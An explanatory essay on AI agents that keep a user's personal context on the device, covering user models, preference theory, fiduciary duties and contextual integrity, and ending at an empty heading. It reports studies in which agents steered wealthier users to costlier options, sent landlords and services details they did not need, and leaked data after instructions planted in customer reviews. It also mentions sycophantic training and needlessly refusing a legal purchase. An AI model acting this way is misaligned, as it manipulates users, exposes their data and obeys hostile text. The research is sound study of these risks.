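# On-device personal context as a resource and risk for agent alignment

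## On-device personal context and the claim made for it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by planning steps and using tools such as a browser or an email account. Personal context is the information about one user that an agent can draw on, such as messages, files, calendar entries, screen activity and past conversations. An agent can use this information to build a user model, a representation of the user that it consults when it makes decisions. Some developers now keep both the personal context and the user model on the user's phone or computer. They claim that this protects privacy and that an agent with a user model will serve the user better than an agent without one. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agent can make poor use of personal context even if the device stores it securely.

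### One request, with more and less context

If a user types "find me a flat", an agent with no personal context can ask about city, budget and size, or it can guess at what suits most people. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that current training favours that kind of guess. Developers tune models on ratings pooled from many people, which in effect optimises for an "average user" who matches no real person well. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the pooled signal favours directness for everybody. A flat-hunting agent built this way would presumably return well-rated, mid-priced places near the centre.

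The results improve as soon as the agent has a short profile of the user (works at the hospital, can pay 1,200 a month, has a cat), because it can discard any listing that breaks a stated condition.

The agent could learn much more from years of messages and bank records on the user's laptop. It might find that the user sends money to a parent every winter, and so can afford a rent of 1,200 in June but not in January. It might find complaints about the bar below the user's last flat, and a message to a friend about leaving the hospital in spring, which would make a two-year lease a bad idea. A short profile would probably contain none of this, partly because the user would not think to mention it. But the same records hold a prescription, an unpaid loan and a recent bonus. A landlord might like to know about the loan, and an agent could show the user more expensive flats because of the bonus.

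### Four forms of user model

Developers build user models in roughly four forms, and the form determines how the model enters a decision.

The simplest form of on-device personal context is a store of retrieved records. Software turns each stored item into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It does the same with the request, finds the nearest items and adds their text to what the language model reads. On a phone, the hard part is deciding what to keep. Lee, Kim and Gong (2026), in *From Volume to Value*, built a system that drops items unrelated to any of the user's preferences, has a language model check the rest, and stores each item it keeps with an instruction on when to use it. At query time, the system adds the embedding of the closest preference to the embedding of the request and searches with the rescaled sum. If the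 user prefers quiet, a search for flats would then land nearer to records about quiet streets. On a test of whether answers respect a user's preferences, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 28% with ordinary retrieval and 66% with this method, and the index shrank from 59 megabytes to under 0.4. However, the method needs a list of preferences, which the user or another program must supply.

A written profile is a page of notes in plain language. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) describes the usual mechanism, in which software summarises past conversations, stores the summaries, and supplies them to the model with later requests. The model does not change. Because the notes must be short, they would leave out details like the January rent problem.

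Another option is a graph of inferred statements. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, defines the nodes as remembered items and the edges as the relations among them. With raw logs and summaries, an agent can retrieve single entries, but the supporting evidence and the contradictions stay implicit. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) feed screenshots to a model that writes statements about the user, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation on screen, the model infers "User is invited to friend's wedding" with confidence 1.0 and guesses, with confidence 0.4, that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. An assistant built on these statements found one of the researchers a suit rental within budget without being asked. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) use a graph to link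 each statement of this kind to the observations that support it, and their system revises a statement when new evidence arrives. An agent looking for flats could query such a graph, find "avoids noise", and follow the edge back to the complaints about the bar.

The last form stores the user model in an adapter, a small set of added weights trained to fit a language model to one user or task. The common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large weight matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W + BA*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 pair for it has 65,536. The adapter shifts the probability of every word the model produces without adding anything to the prompt.

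Training an adapter usually takes more memory than a phone has. In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using a second network, which Google's servers would train once for everyone. On the phone, that network reads examples of the user's writing and outputs a finished adapter, which the phone attaches to the language model for each query. They recommend adapters for lasting traits such as tone, and retrieval for immediate needs. For example, an adapter could make a letter to a landlord sound like the user, while retrieval would get the date of the viewing from the calendar.

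The forms differ in how far a user can check them. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposed design for agent memory, notes that people can see, correct and delete text, records and graph nodes, whereas knowledge held in weights feels seamless but is less transparent. If an agent has wrongly concluded that its user is rich, the user can delete that sentence from a text memory but would struggle to find the same conclusion among 65,536 numbers. Most working systems mix the forms.

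### On-device and hybrid processing

On-device means that hardware the user holds both stores and processes the data. A system that sends part of the work to servers is a hybrid, even if the stored data stays on the device. Shaikh and colleagues keep their statements about the user on the user's machine, but in their tests the language model that wrote those statements ran on secure servers. According to *OpenJarvis* (2026), a project to run personal AI locally, most personal AI systems still send every query to a large cloud model, often with sensitive data included.

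*PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid agent in which a controller on the device, backed by a small model, plans the task and keeps a profile and a history of earlier tasks. When a step is too hard for the small model, the controller sends a cloud model a message, the payload, containing an instruction and some supporting context. The cloud model receives only the payload and returns candidates, and the controller finishes the job with the private data it held back. The weakness is that the payload may contain more than the cloud model needs. To find a dentist, the cloud model needs a rough location and the type of service, but a controller built to maximise task success may also send the exact address, the insurance number, the week's calendar and the names of previous dentists.

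In *AgBench*, Han, Saikumar and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 tasks, one at a time, in four arrangements on a high-end desktop PC and counted how many of the 527 sensitive items in the task files appeared in the cloud model's inputs.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed, of 60 | Sensitive items reaching the cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 35 | 0% |
| Hybrid, cloud model in charge | 39 | 71% |
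| Hybrid, local model in charge | 44 | 22% |
| Cloud model only | 50 | 76% |

The number of tasks completed varied by up to six between repeat runs, so the two hybrids may be equally capable. They differ far more in how much data they expose. When a cloud model directs a local one, almost nothing is hidden from the cloud model because it needs the files to direct the work. Local processing also took longer, about seven minutes compared with two on the tasks that every arrangement completed. These were general tasks such as file analysis and terminal work, so the figures measure the drawbacks of running locally but not the value of knowing the user.

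### What it means to serve the user

The dispute is about fidelity, which is how closely an agent's actions serve the user's real interests, meaning what the user would endorse when informed and on reflection. These interests are distinct from the user's instructions, momentary wishes and settled preferences. For example, a user might instruct an agent to "find me a flat". Their momentary wish might be for the loft with the roof terrace that they saved at one in the morning, while their settled preference, which has lasted through three tenancies, is for quiet. Their interest is in a home whose rent they can still pay after leaving the hospital.

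Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws finer distinctions, and fidelity falls between two of his categories: informed preference, which is what a person would want if rational and informed, and interest, which is what is objectively best for that person. Gabriel points out that the two can differ because a fully informed person can still want something self-destructive. Fidelity keeps the user's own endorsement as the final test. That stops an agent from imposing a theory of the good life on its user, but it offers little guidance when someone reflects carefully and still chooses badly. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a similar progression, from the preferences a user states, through those that behaviour reveals, to "deep" preferences that would best satisfy the user's values and commitments.

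Failures of fidelity can look like product quality problems, but they belong to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want and value, because an agent can pass every general safety test and still serve a particular user badly. Gabriel makes the more general point that a system may be safe and reliable and yet far from what is best for us.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Safe for Whom?*. Professionals in health and finance wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. Three leading models of the time answered common questions on health and money, and another language model rated the safety of each answer, once without the user's profile and once with it. Adding the profile lowered the score of the same answers from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, while scores for users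 with low vulnerability held steady or rose. The two-point drop is a rough figure because the researchers did not formally validate the ratings against human experts, but scores for highly vulnerable users fell for all three models in both fields.

In their follow-up experiment, the researchers added as many as five relevant facts about the user to the question, but the answers still weren't safe enough to close the gap. This is evidence against the view that information alone solves the problem. A supporter of local context can reply that five years of records would give a model far more information than five facts. Models may also make poor use of the facts they get.

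### The case for keeping context local

Chandra's essay *The Personal Context Graph* argues that ordinary records show what a person did but not why. A phone has a record of an order for Thai food, for example, but it could also have evidence that the user was stressed, that it was raining and that a partner was working late. Most of the traces that explain decisions are ones people would never hand over, such as those about money worries, relationship trouble, health or frustration at work. A cloud service therefore cannot get them, however good its model, but a model on the phone can read them there. Chandra calls this a "structural advantage".

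Chandra's claim has some merit. The user's reason for leaving the last flat is in messages to a friend, and letting agencies' forms have no field for it. Running these systems locally has also become more practical. Lee and colleagues ran their retrieval on a folding phone in about five milliseconds per query, and the observer that Shao and colleagues built, which watches the screen and learns when to offer help, runs on a single consumer graphics card. Local context might also be most useful to people who are least like the "average user".

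The premise is weaker than it sounds, though. Chandra does not measure what people refuse to upload, and if *OpenJarvis* is right about current practice, many already send sensitive material to cloud models. The essay also addresses builders as much as users. It recommends the personal context graph as a commercial moat because "the switching cost is your entire behavioral history." Locking users in benefits the vendor, but it is hard to see how it serves the users. Finally, working out that someone orders takeaway under stress explains the habit but does not settle whether an agent should encourage it.

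### Three doubts

The first doubt is whether private data reveals people's interests at all. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Preferences are adaptive when people want less because they have learned to expect less. Someone who has only ever rented damp rooms, for example, may never search for a dry one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences differ across time horizons and that people partly form them while interacting with a system. A snapshot of the data can therefore misrepresent longer-term commitments, and it may partly reflect the agent's own influence.

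Another doubt is that an agent can leak private details when it acts for the user. Renting a flat requires disclosing some information, and once the agent enters a fact in a landlord's form, it no longer matters where that fact was stored. The theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, starts from cases like this. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) gave 17 openly available models a user's private details and had them make simulated bookings, including flat applications. With an ordinary form, the agents sent a detail the service did not need in 2.4% of attempts. Adding two fields marked "recommended" raised that to 58%.

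An agent can also use its user model to steer the user. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents identical requests along with invented inboxes and profiles of richer and poorer users. Eight of the agents systematically recommended more expensive options to the richer users. One agent suggested a $91 economy ticket when it knew nothing about the user, but a $601 business-class seat after reading three emails about finance. Priyanshu and colleagues concede that a price gap does not by itself prove harm, since a wealthy traveller may want the better seat. But some agents still recommended more expensive options when the user had asked for the cheapest, and the user's possible taste for better seats does not justify that.

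### Who might misuse a user model

Sampson and Bogen expect AI companies to try paid recommendations, product placement and referral fees. They doubt that subscriptions remove the incentive to collect personal data, because a firm that depends on renewals also profits from knowing its customers well. On-device storage limits what a vendor can read, but the vendor still writes the software that reads the data.

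Keeping so much personal data in one place benefits an outside attacker. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that observes and retains more personalises better but also exposes more if a malicious party gets in. Local storage removes the central database of millions of users, but each device still holds a very complete record of its user.

Landlords, shops, booking sites and other parties the agent deals with can ask it for personal information instead of breaking into a system to get it. They can also plant text for the agent to find. When Liu placed instructions to AI assistants inside customer reviews, the requested personal detail reached the provider in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the instructions.

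The agent itself also belongs on the list, because a badly chosen objective is enough to cause harm without malice from anyone. Priyanshu and colleagues assume no intentions in the agents they tested, and nobody had told those agents to charge the rich more. The observer that Shao and colleagues built learns from whether users engage with its suggestions or dismiss them, which is a sensible way to learn when to interrupt. They warn that such continual adaptation may also reinforce undesirable habits or overfit to a passing phase. An agent that learned about flats in the same way might favour listings with roof terraces just because its user always opens them.

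## Theory: can private data show what is good for a person?

An agent that favours flats with roof terraces because its user always opens those listings is treating behaviour as a measure of what the user wants. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model in which this assumption fails even for a company whose only aim is to make its users happy. They had social media feeds in mind, but the model fits any stream of items, including flat listings.

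### Two systems in one user

The model splits the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead, and decides whether to start a session at all. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Four quantities describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
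- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While system 2 is interested, there is a 1 − *q* chance after each item that it has had enough. This part of the session therefore lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, just as it takes six rolls on average to throw a six. Each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. After that the user would like to stop, but can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W* because the user gets nothing from it and loses the time. Adding the two parts gives:

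Expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the utility would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away, so length and utility are both zero. The table shows three users with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| | Interested user | Hooked user | User drawn in by a shared link |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* | 0.9 | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| *p* | 0 | 0.8 | 8/9 |
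| Listings viewed while interested | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Listings viewed on impulse | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Total listings viewed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Net utility | +10 | +2 | −6 |

All three look equally engaged. The user who loses 6 would never have opened the app on purpose, but Kleinberg and colleagues allow for content that appears inside another app, where the user sees it without a system 2 decision to open it. An agent that pushes listings to the lock screen would presumably have the same effect.

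In the model, a company that optimises for session length can make the user worse off. Suppose the hooked user's app starts with listings that are not moreish at all (*p* = 0) and gradually selects for moreishness. Sessions grow from 6 listings to 12 while utility falls from 6 to zero. The user quits once *p* passes 6/7, but until then the company would see session length rise steadily. If the more moreish listings are also better, though, length and utility can rise together for a while before they diverge.

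### Which private records would help

A longer log of sessions would not distinguish these users. In the model, session length comes from two waiting times, one that depends on *q* and one that depends on *p*, and swapping the two numbers leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged. With *v* = 4 and *W* = 1, a user with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5 views 6 listings on average and gains 14, while a user with *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8 also views 6 on average but gains only 2. Kleinberg and colleagues add that this limit also applies to well-meaning third parties. A browser plugin that re-ranked a feed for the user's benefit, based only on the user's activity, would also end up promoting whatever held attention. An on-device agent that only logs clicks has the same limit.

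Evidence of regret would help much more. In this example the interested user wanted to see 5 listings and the hooked user wanted to see 2, so asking how long they had meant to spend would tell them apart. A message such as "lost another evening to flat listings" gives some of the same information, and it is on the user's phone, where the listings company can't read it. Satisfaction ratings after each session would also help, because the interested user's satisfaction rises with session length, while the hooked user's falls once sessions get long enough.

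Deleting an app is a more ambiguous signal. People delete apps that bore them, but also apps they like and can't put down. If sessions grew longer for weeks before the deletion, that suggests the user had trouble stopping. An agent could also watch how the user responds to break reminders, since a user who is still interested tends to carry on, while one who is hooked tends to leave.

Stated goals vary in the same way. "In bed by eleven" is some evidence of when system 2 wants to stop, if the user still means it. "Find a flat by June" is a goal both users could share, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

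### Learning goals by helping

An agent can weigh several hypotheses about the user's goals instead of committing to one reading of these records. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. A robot that sees its owner want coffee every morning should learn to make coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Since its reward depends on getting θ right, the robot has a reason to learn and ask questions even if nobody programs it to.

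Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state of the world and its beliefs about θ. So in this theory, the ideal user model is a set of probabilities over what the user might want. A profile that records one answer as fact omits some of that information.

One of their examples shows why ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to what a person values. A human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. A human who ignored the effect on the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that the human strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 0.04 less, the robot infers near-indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2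 more than the 90 paperclips.

People teach like this only when they know somebody is learning from them. Nobody wrote their old messages or made their bank transfers to instruct a future agent, so an agent can learn poorly from even a very large archive.

The original game also assumes that the human acts rationally and knows θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the rationality assumption and makes much larger games solvable, but it still assumes that the human knows θ. This assumption fails for a user who hasn't decided whether to leave the hospital.

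### Goals and mistakes

To infer a person's goals from their behaviour, an agent must assume something about how goals turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a planner, which includes the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. They prove that for any set of goals, some planner would produce the person's behaviour. This holds even if the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any archive could supply.

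For instance, a user who keeps opening listings with roof terraces might want a terrace and choose well. The same clicks fit a user who dislikes terraces and reliably picks what they dislike, or one who wants nothing in particular and clicks out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out the implausible ones. An explanation that reverses both the user's goals and how they choose is about as simple as the sensible one, and a realistic account of human biases is more complicated than the implausible alternatives. Without any assumption about how the user chooses, an agent can't rule out goals under which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

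They conclude that the agent needs "normative assumptions" about which actions count as mistakes, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. This applies to messages as well as clicks. A text expressing regret is also behaviour, and the agent has to assume that it is sincere and considered.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other irrational and often agree in those judgments, so they must share many of these assumptions. A language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed some of them. It would then apply them to the user's records, with any errors they contain, rather than learn them from those records.

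### Whether there is a settled interest to find

Kleinberg and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they side with system 2. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to such assumptions in economics in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Many economists treat departures from rational choice as errors and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly, which Infante and colleagues call "preference purification". They argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, which they find implausible. Someone torn between the loft and the quiet street may have no settled ranking underneath, in which case more data can't uncover one.

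*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. An agent can notice that a user's desires to have the loft, leave the hospital job and stay out of debt conflict, without assuming that there is a perfect reasoner inside the user. This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it gives an agent limited help. The user could restore consistency by giving up the loft or by keeping the job, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

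A related objection applies to the word "informed" in the definition of fidelity. Norlin (1995), reviewing work by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes accounts on which what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed version of that person would advise. Rosati objects that someone's good must connect with what that person cares about. A version of the user who had vividly grasped every life open to them might care about quite different things. A modest reading of "informed" is therefore safer. The user should know the rent, the length of the lease and the noise from the bar, but doesn't need to have imagined every possible life.

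*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that alignment research should stop treating preferences as basic. A practical reason is that an agent can influence what its user wants, which *Constructive Alignment* warns about. If an agent showed its user only lofts for a month, the user could come to want a loft, and the agent could then have a perfect record of satisfying that want. Someone who measured only satisfaction couldn't tell this apart from respect for the user's own choices.

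Private records can still reveal a conflict that the user has overlooked, such as one between a two-year lease and a plan to resign in spring. The user should decide how to resolve it, so the agent has to ask.

### When a question is worth asking

Questions take effort to answer, and every answer discloses something. Decision theorists weigh these drawbacks against the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to assistance games played by language models. The agent lists several guesses at what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its action. It asks only when asking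 has a higher expected value than acting at once, after subtracting a penalty for each option.

On a household planning test with simulated users, this agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct a finished answer, asking first often had no benefit by the method's estimate. Ordinary reasoning models adapted poorly, and asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

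An agent that serves one person for years should also count later uses of an answer when deciding whether to ask a question. In *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define a question's long-term value as the expected gain over all future tasks minus a single penalty for effort and disclosure risk. In their example, asking about a seat preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking never asks, even though the gain over four bookings is 0.20, which exceeds the penalty.

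The experiment tested several policies on 180 synthetic users, each with 10 tasks worth up to 1 point apiece. Net utility is task utility minus a penalty for asking and disclosing.

| Policy | Questions per user | Task utility | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask if it pays on the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Ask if it pays over future tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
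| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |

Asking about everything produced the best task results but the worst net result, well below asking nothing. The size of that gap depends on the penalties the researchers chose for asking questions. If the penalties were about two-fifths as large, the two net results would be equal. Most of the penalty is for effort, so local storage that removed every disclosure risk would raise the net result for asking about everything only to 5.27.

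Looking ahead helped a little over 10 tasks and more over 20. But over 20 tasks, the agent acquired 80% of the preferences that were worth acquiring only if used repeatedly, while a planner with perfect foresight acquired 45%, which suggests that the agent asked too much. Predicting a user's future tasks from their history worked no better than assuming that all kinds of task were equally likely. Wang and colleagues suspect that their regular, artificial task mix may explain this, so this result is weak evidence against using personal history.

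A good question also has to engage the user's system 2. In an extension of the two-system model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that making a user choose what comes next interrupts system 1, but that previews of the options can trigger it again. Asking "Do you still want to keep the rent under 1,200?" might therefore get a more considered answer than showing the user three photographs of roof terraces and a button.

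### The agent as fiduciary

All this assumes that the agent uses the answers for the user's benefit. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent on the user's own device could fill this role. Platforms see only what happens inside their own apps, and they train their systems to maximise retention and revenue. A more capable model pursues those aims more effectively, but is not therefore more benevolent. The paper proposes a hybrid agent, owned and controlled by the user, that draws on records from every app and makes the final choice on the device.

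This could act as a check on platforms. A listings site might rank flats by the commission they bring in, and an agent that knows about the January rent problem could re-rank them accordingly. *AI loyalty* (2020) suggests that a loyal assistant might be more faithful than a human professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) replies that an agent without self-interest can still fail to act consistently in the user's best interests.

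The main weakness in the fiduciary argument is that moving the data does not change the objective that the developer trained into the model. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say developers usually train language models by having raters compare responses within a single session and rewarding the ones they prefer. This favours answers that please immediately, including unwarranted agreement, and commercial pressure to retain users pushes the same way. Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, also warn that preferences in the moment may be a poor guide to long-term benefit. A model trained this way keeps the same tendencies when it runs on a phone. Instructing it to act in the user's best interest may not be enough either, since many of the agents that Priyanshu and colleagues tested had that instruction and still steered richer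 users towards more expensive options.

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for the phone maker Huawei, concede much of this. The provider sets the agent's defaults and decides which services it can find, and without safeguards, they write, it "inherits the same incentive to extract rents". They therefore want users to be able to inspect and override the agent's preferences, and to switch providers without losing their stored data. These conditions concern ownership and governance, and a vendor could ship an on-device agent that meets none of them. They also propose that agents and platforms share revenue so that platforms have a reason to cooperate. This fits poorly with the rest of their argument, because a company that earns money from each booking its agent completes has a reason to make the agent complete more bookings.

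Lawyers who write about loyalty put the duty on companies. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping agent with a hidden instruction to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. Such an agent works partly for the company that deployed it, and the company could hide the same instruction in software that runs entirely on a phone. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour to the developer. Under these duties, developers may make money but not put their commercial interest above the user's, and they must disclose material changes. For an on-device agent, that would presumably include an update that changed how it ranked flats.

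Local data could still help someone build a better objective. Anderson and colleagues want developers to reward delayed outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards goals, but they note that platforms rarely learn what happens after a conversation ends. An agent on the user's phone might see whether the user was short of money in January or renewed the lease a year later. Someone would have to decide to train or select agents on that evidence.

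A loyal agent would also need to know when to object. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) takes the case of a user who asks for the best vape. A strict fiduciary might refuse because vaping is bad for the user, which would override a choice that the user is entitled to make. The paper argues that a fiduciary should advise and leave the decision to the user. The agent would still need a view on which choices deserve a warning. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* treats the line between a user's error and a genuine preference as a judgement the developer makes, and suggests that independent reviewers with no commercial stake might check it. If the agent warns its user against the loft with the roof terrace, it will be applying a rule that the vendor wrote before the user searched for a flat.

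## Theory: contextual integrity and the limits of keeping data local

When an agent looks for a flat for its user, a landlord will want the user's name and proof of income, and may ask why the user insists on a building with a lift. A loyal agent could still get these disclosures wrong, because good intentions don't determine what a landlord ought to know. Under contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, a disclosure is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from.

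### Norms and the five parameters

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, wanted to explain what is wrong with public surveillance, such as closed-circuit television. Existing theories handled it badly, partly because they gave little protection to anything a person had already let others see. She argued that every part of life has norms about information, including being out on the street. Norms of appropriateness cover which facts people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution cover how those facts may travel. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example that it is appropriate for patients to tell a doctor about their physical condition, but not about their salary. A landlord, by contrast, may generally be told about a tenant's salary but not their physical condition.

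In later versions of the theory, each norm has five parameters. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists them as follows:

- The subject is the person the information is about.
- The sender passes it on.
- The recipient gets it.
- The information type is what it concerns, such as a diagnosis or a salary.
- The transmission principle is the condition on the flow, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law".

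A change in any one parameter of an information flow can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Nissenbaum argues that a street camera changes the transmission principle even if, as its defenders say, any passer-by could see the same people. People can look back at a passer-by, but they can't see who is watching the footage.

The theory starts from entrenched norms that a community already follows, many of them unwritten. For example, colleagues don't ask about each other's salaries, while building owners expect tenants to show their finances. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of such norms because she takes them to be a settled compromise among many interests.

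### When a breach is justified

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* sets out the current test for a new practice. An evaluator identifies the setting, describes the information flow by its five parameters, and compares it with the norms that apply. If the flow conforms, the analysis stops. If it breaks a norm, or if no norm covers it, the evaluator asks who gains and who loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

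The purpose of a social context can change whether sharing information is appropriate. When an employer wants to know about a patient's health, the patient's embarrassment can be weighed against the employer's wish to hire healthy people. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning sometimes allows a doctor to report a contagious disease to health officials over the patient's objections, because containing disease is also a purpose of medicine.

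Agents that read years of a user's messages are so new that few norms cover them. The user gets a better search for a flat, but the friends who wrote the messages get nothing and bear some of the risk. People might also confide less in a friend whose agent reads their messages. An evaluator could still approve the practice, perhaps on condition that the agent uses friends' messages only to advise the user and never repeats them to anyone else.

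### A norm written in logic

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of the theory into formal logic so that software could check flows against norms. Nissenbaum was one of the group. Their logic can express ideas from several US privacy laws, including HIPAA, which covers health records. As an example of a HIPAA rule, Nissenbaum gives one under which a "covered entity", such as a hospital, can disclose psychotherapy notes to a patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved. For a message from *p₁* to *p₂* that contains information of type *t* about person *q*, the norm is roughly:

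inrole(*p₁*, covered-entity) ∧ inrole(*p₂*, patient) ∧ *q* = *p₂* ∧ *t* ∈ psychotherapy-notes → ◇⁻ ∃*p* (inrole(*p*, psychiatrist-of-*q*) ∧ send(*p*, *p₁*, approval))

The part before the arrow specifies the sender, recipient, subject and information type, and the part after it is the transmission principle. The symbol ◇⁻ means "at some earlier time", so the psychiatrist must already have sent an approval.

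This is a negative norm, which allows a flow *only if* a condition holds, whereas a positive norm allows a flow *if* a condition holds. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues (2011) explain that a message complies when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies to it. Suppose an agent may send health information to the user's doctor for treatment, but may send psychotherapy notes only with the user's approval. A message to the doctor about treating sore joints complies. If the agent attaches the notes without asking, the message no longer complies, even though the doctor is a proper recipient.

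Members of the same group later formalised all of HIPAA's privacy rule and found that software can't decide some of its conditions, such as those about the purpose of a disclosure or what somebody believed at the time. Their audit program therefore treats each fact as true, false or unknown, checks what it can against the logs, and leaves the rest to a human auditor. An agent would have similar trouble when a landlord asks for a payslip. It can establish who is asking and for what, but not whether the landlord will use the payslip only to check that the user can afford the rent.

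### One illness, three messages

Suppose the agent has learned from a prescription and some messages that its user has rheumatoid arthritis, which makes stairs and night shifts painful. It drafts three messages that mention the illness.

| | To the doctor | To the landlord | To the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user, as a patient | The user, as an applicant | The user, as an employee |
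| Sender | The agent, for the patient | The agent, for the applicant | The agent, for the employee |
| Recipient | The user's rheumatologist | The owner of the flat | The user's line manager |
| Information type | Diagnosis, symptoms, medication | Diagnosis | Diagnosis, medication |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | With the application, no confidentiality | With a request for fewer night shifts, no confidentiality |
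| Likely verdict | Conforms | Breach | Breach |

The message to the doctor is the most detailed of the three and the least troubling. The message to the landlord needs a justification, because landlords have a customary claim to know about a tenant's income but not about joint disease. It might help the user get a flat near the lift, but "needs step-free access" would do that without naming a disease. The diagnosis itself does little to serve the purposes of renting, and it gives the landlord a reason to prefer another tenant.

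The message to the employer is harder to judge because workplaces differ, and a manager may need some explanation before changing a rota. If the agent instead sent the same diagnosis in confidence to an occupational health nurse, changing only the recipient and the transmission principle, the disclosure would probably conform to the norms of that context.

This user works at a hospital, possibly in the same building as the rheumatologist. Nissenbaum warns against thinking of contexts as places. An agent that stored "the hospital" as a single trusted contact could send medical details to the rota office.

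### What local storage removes

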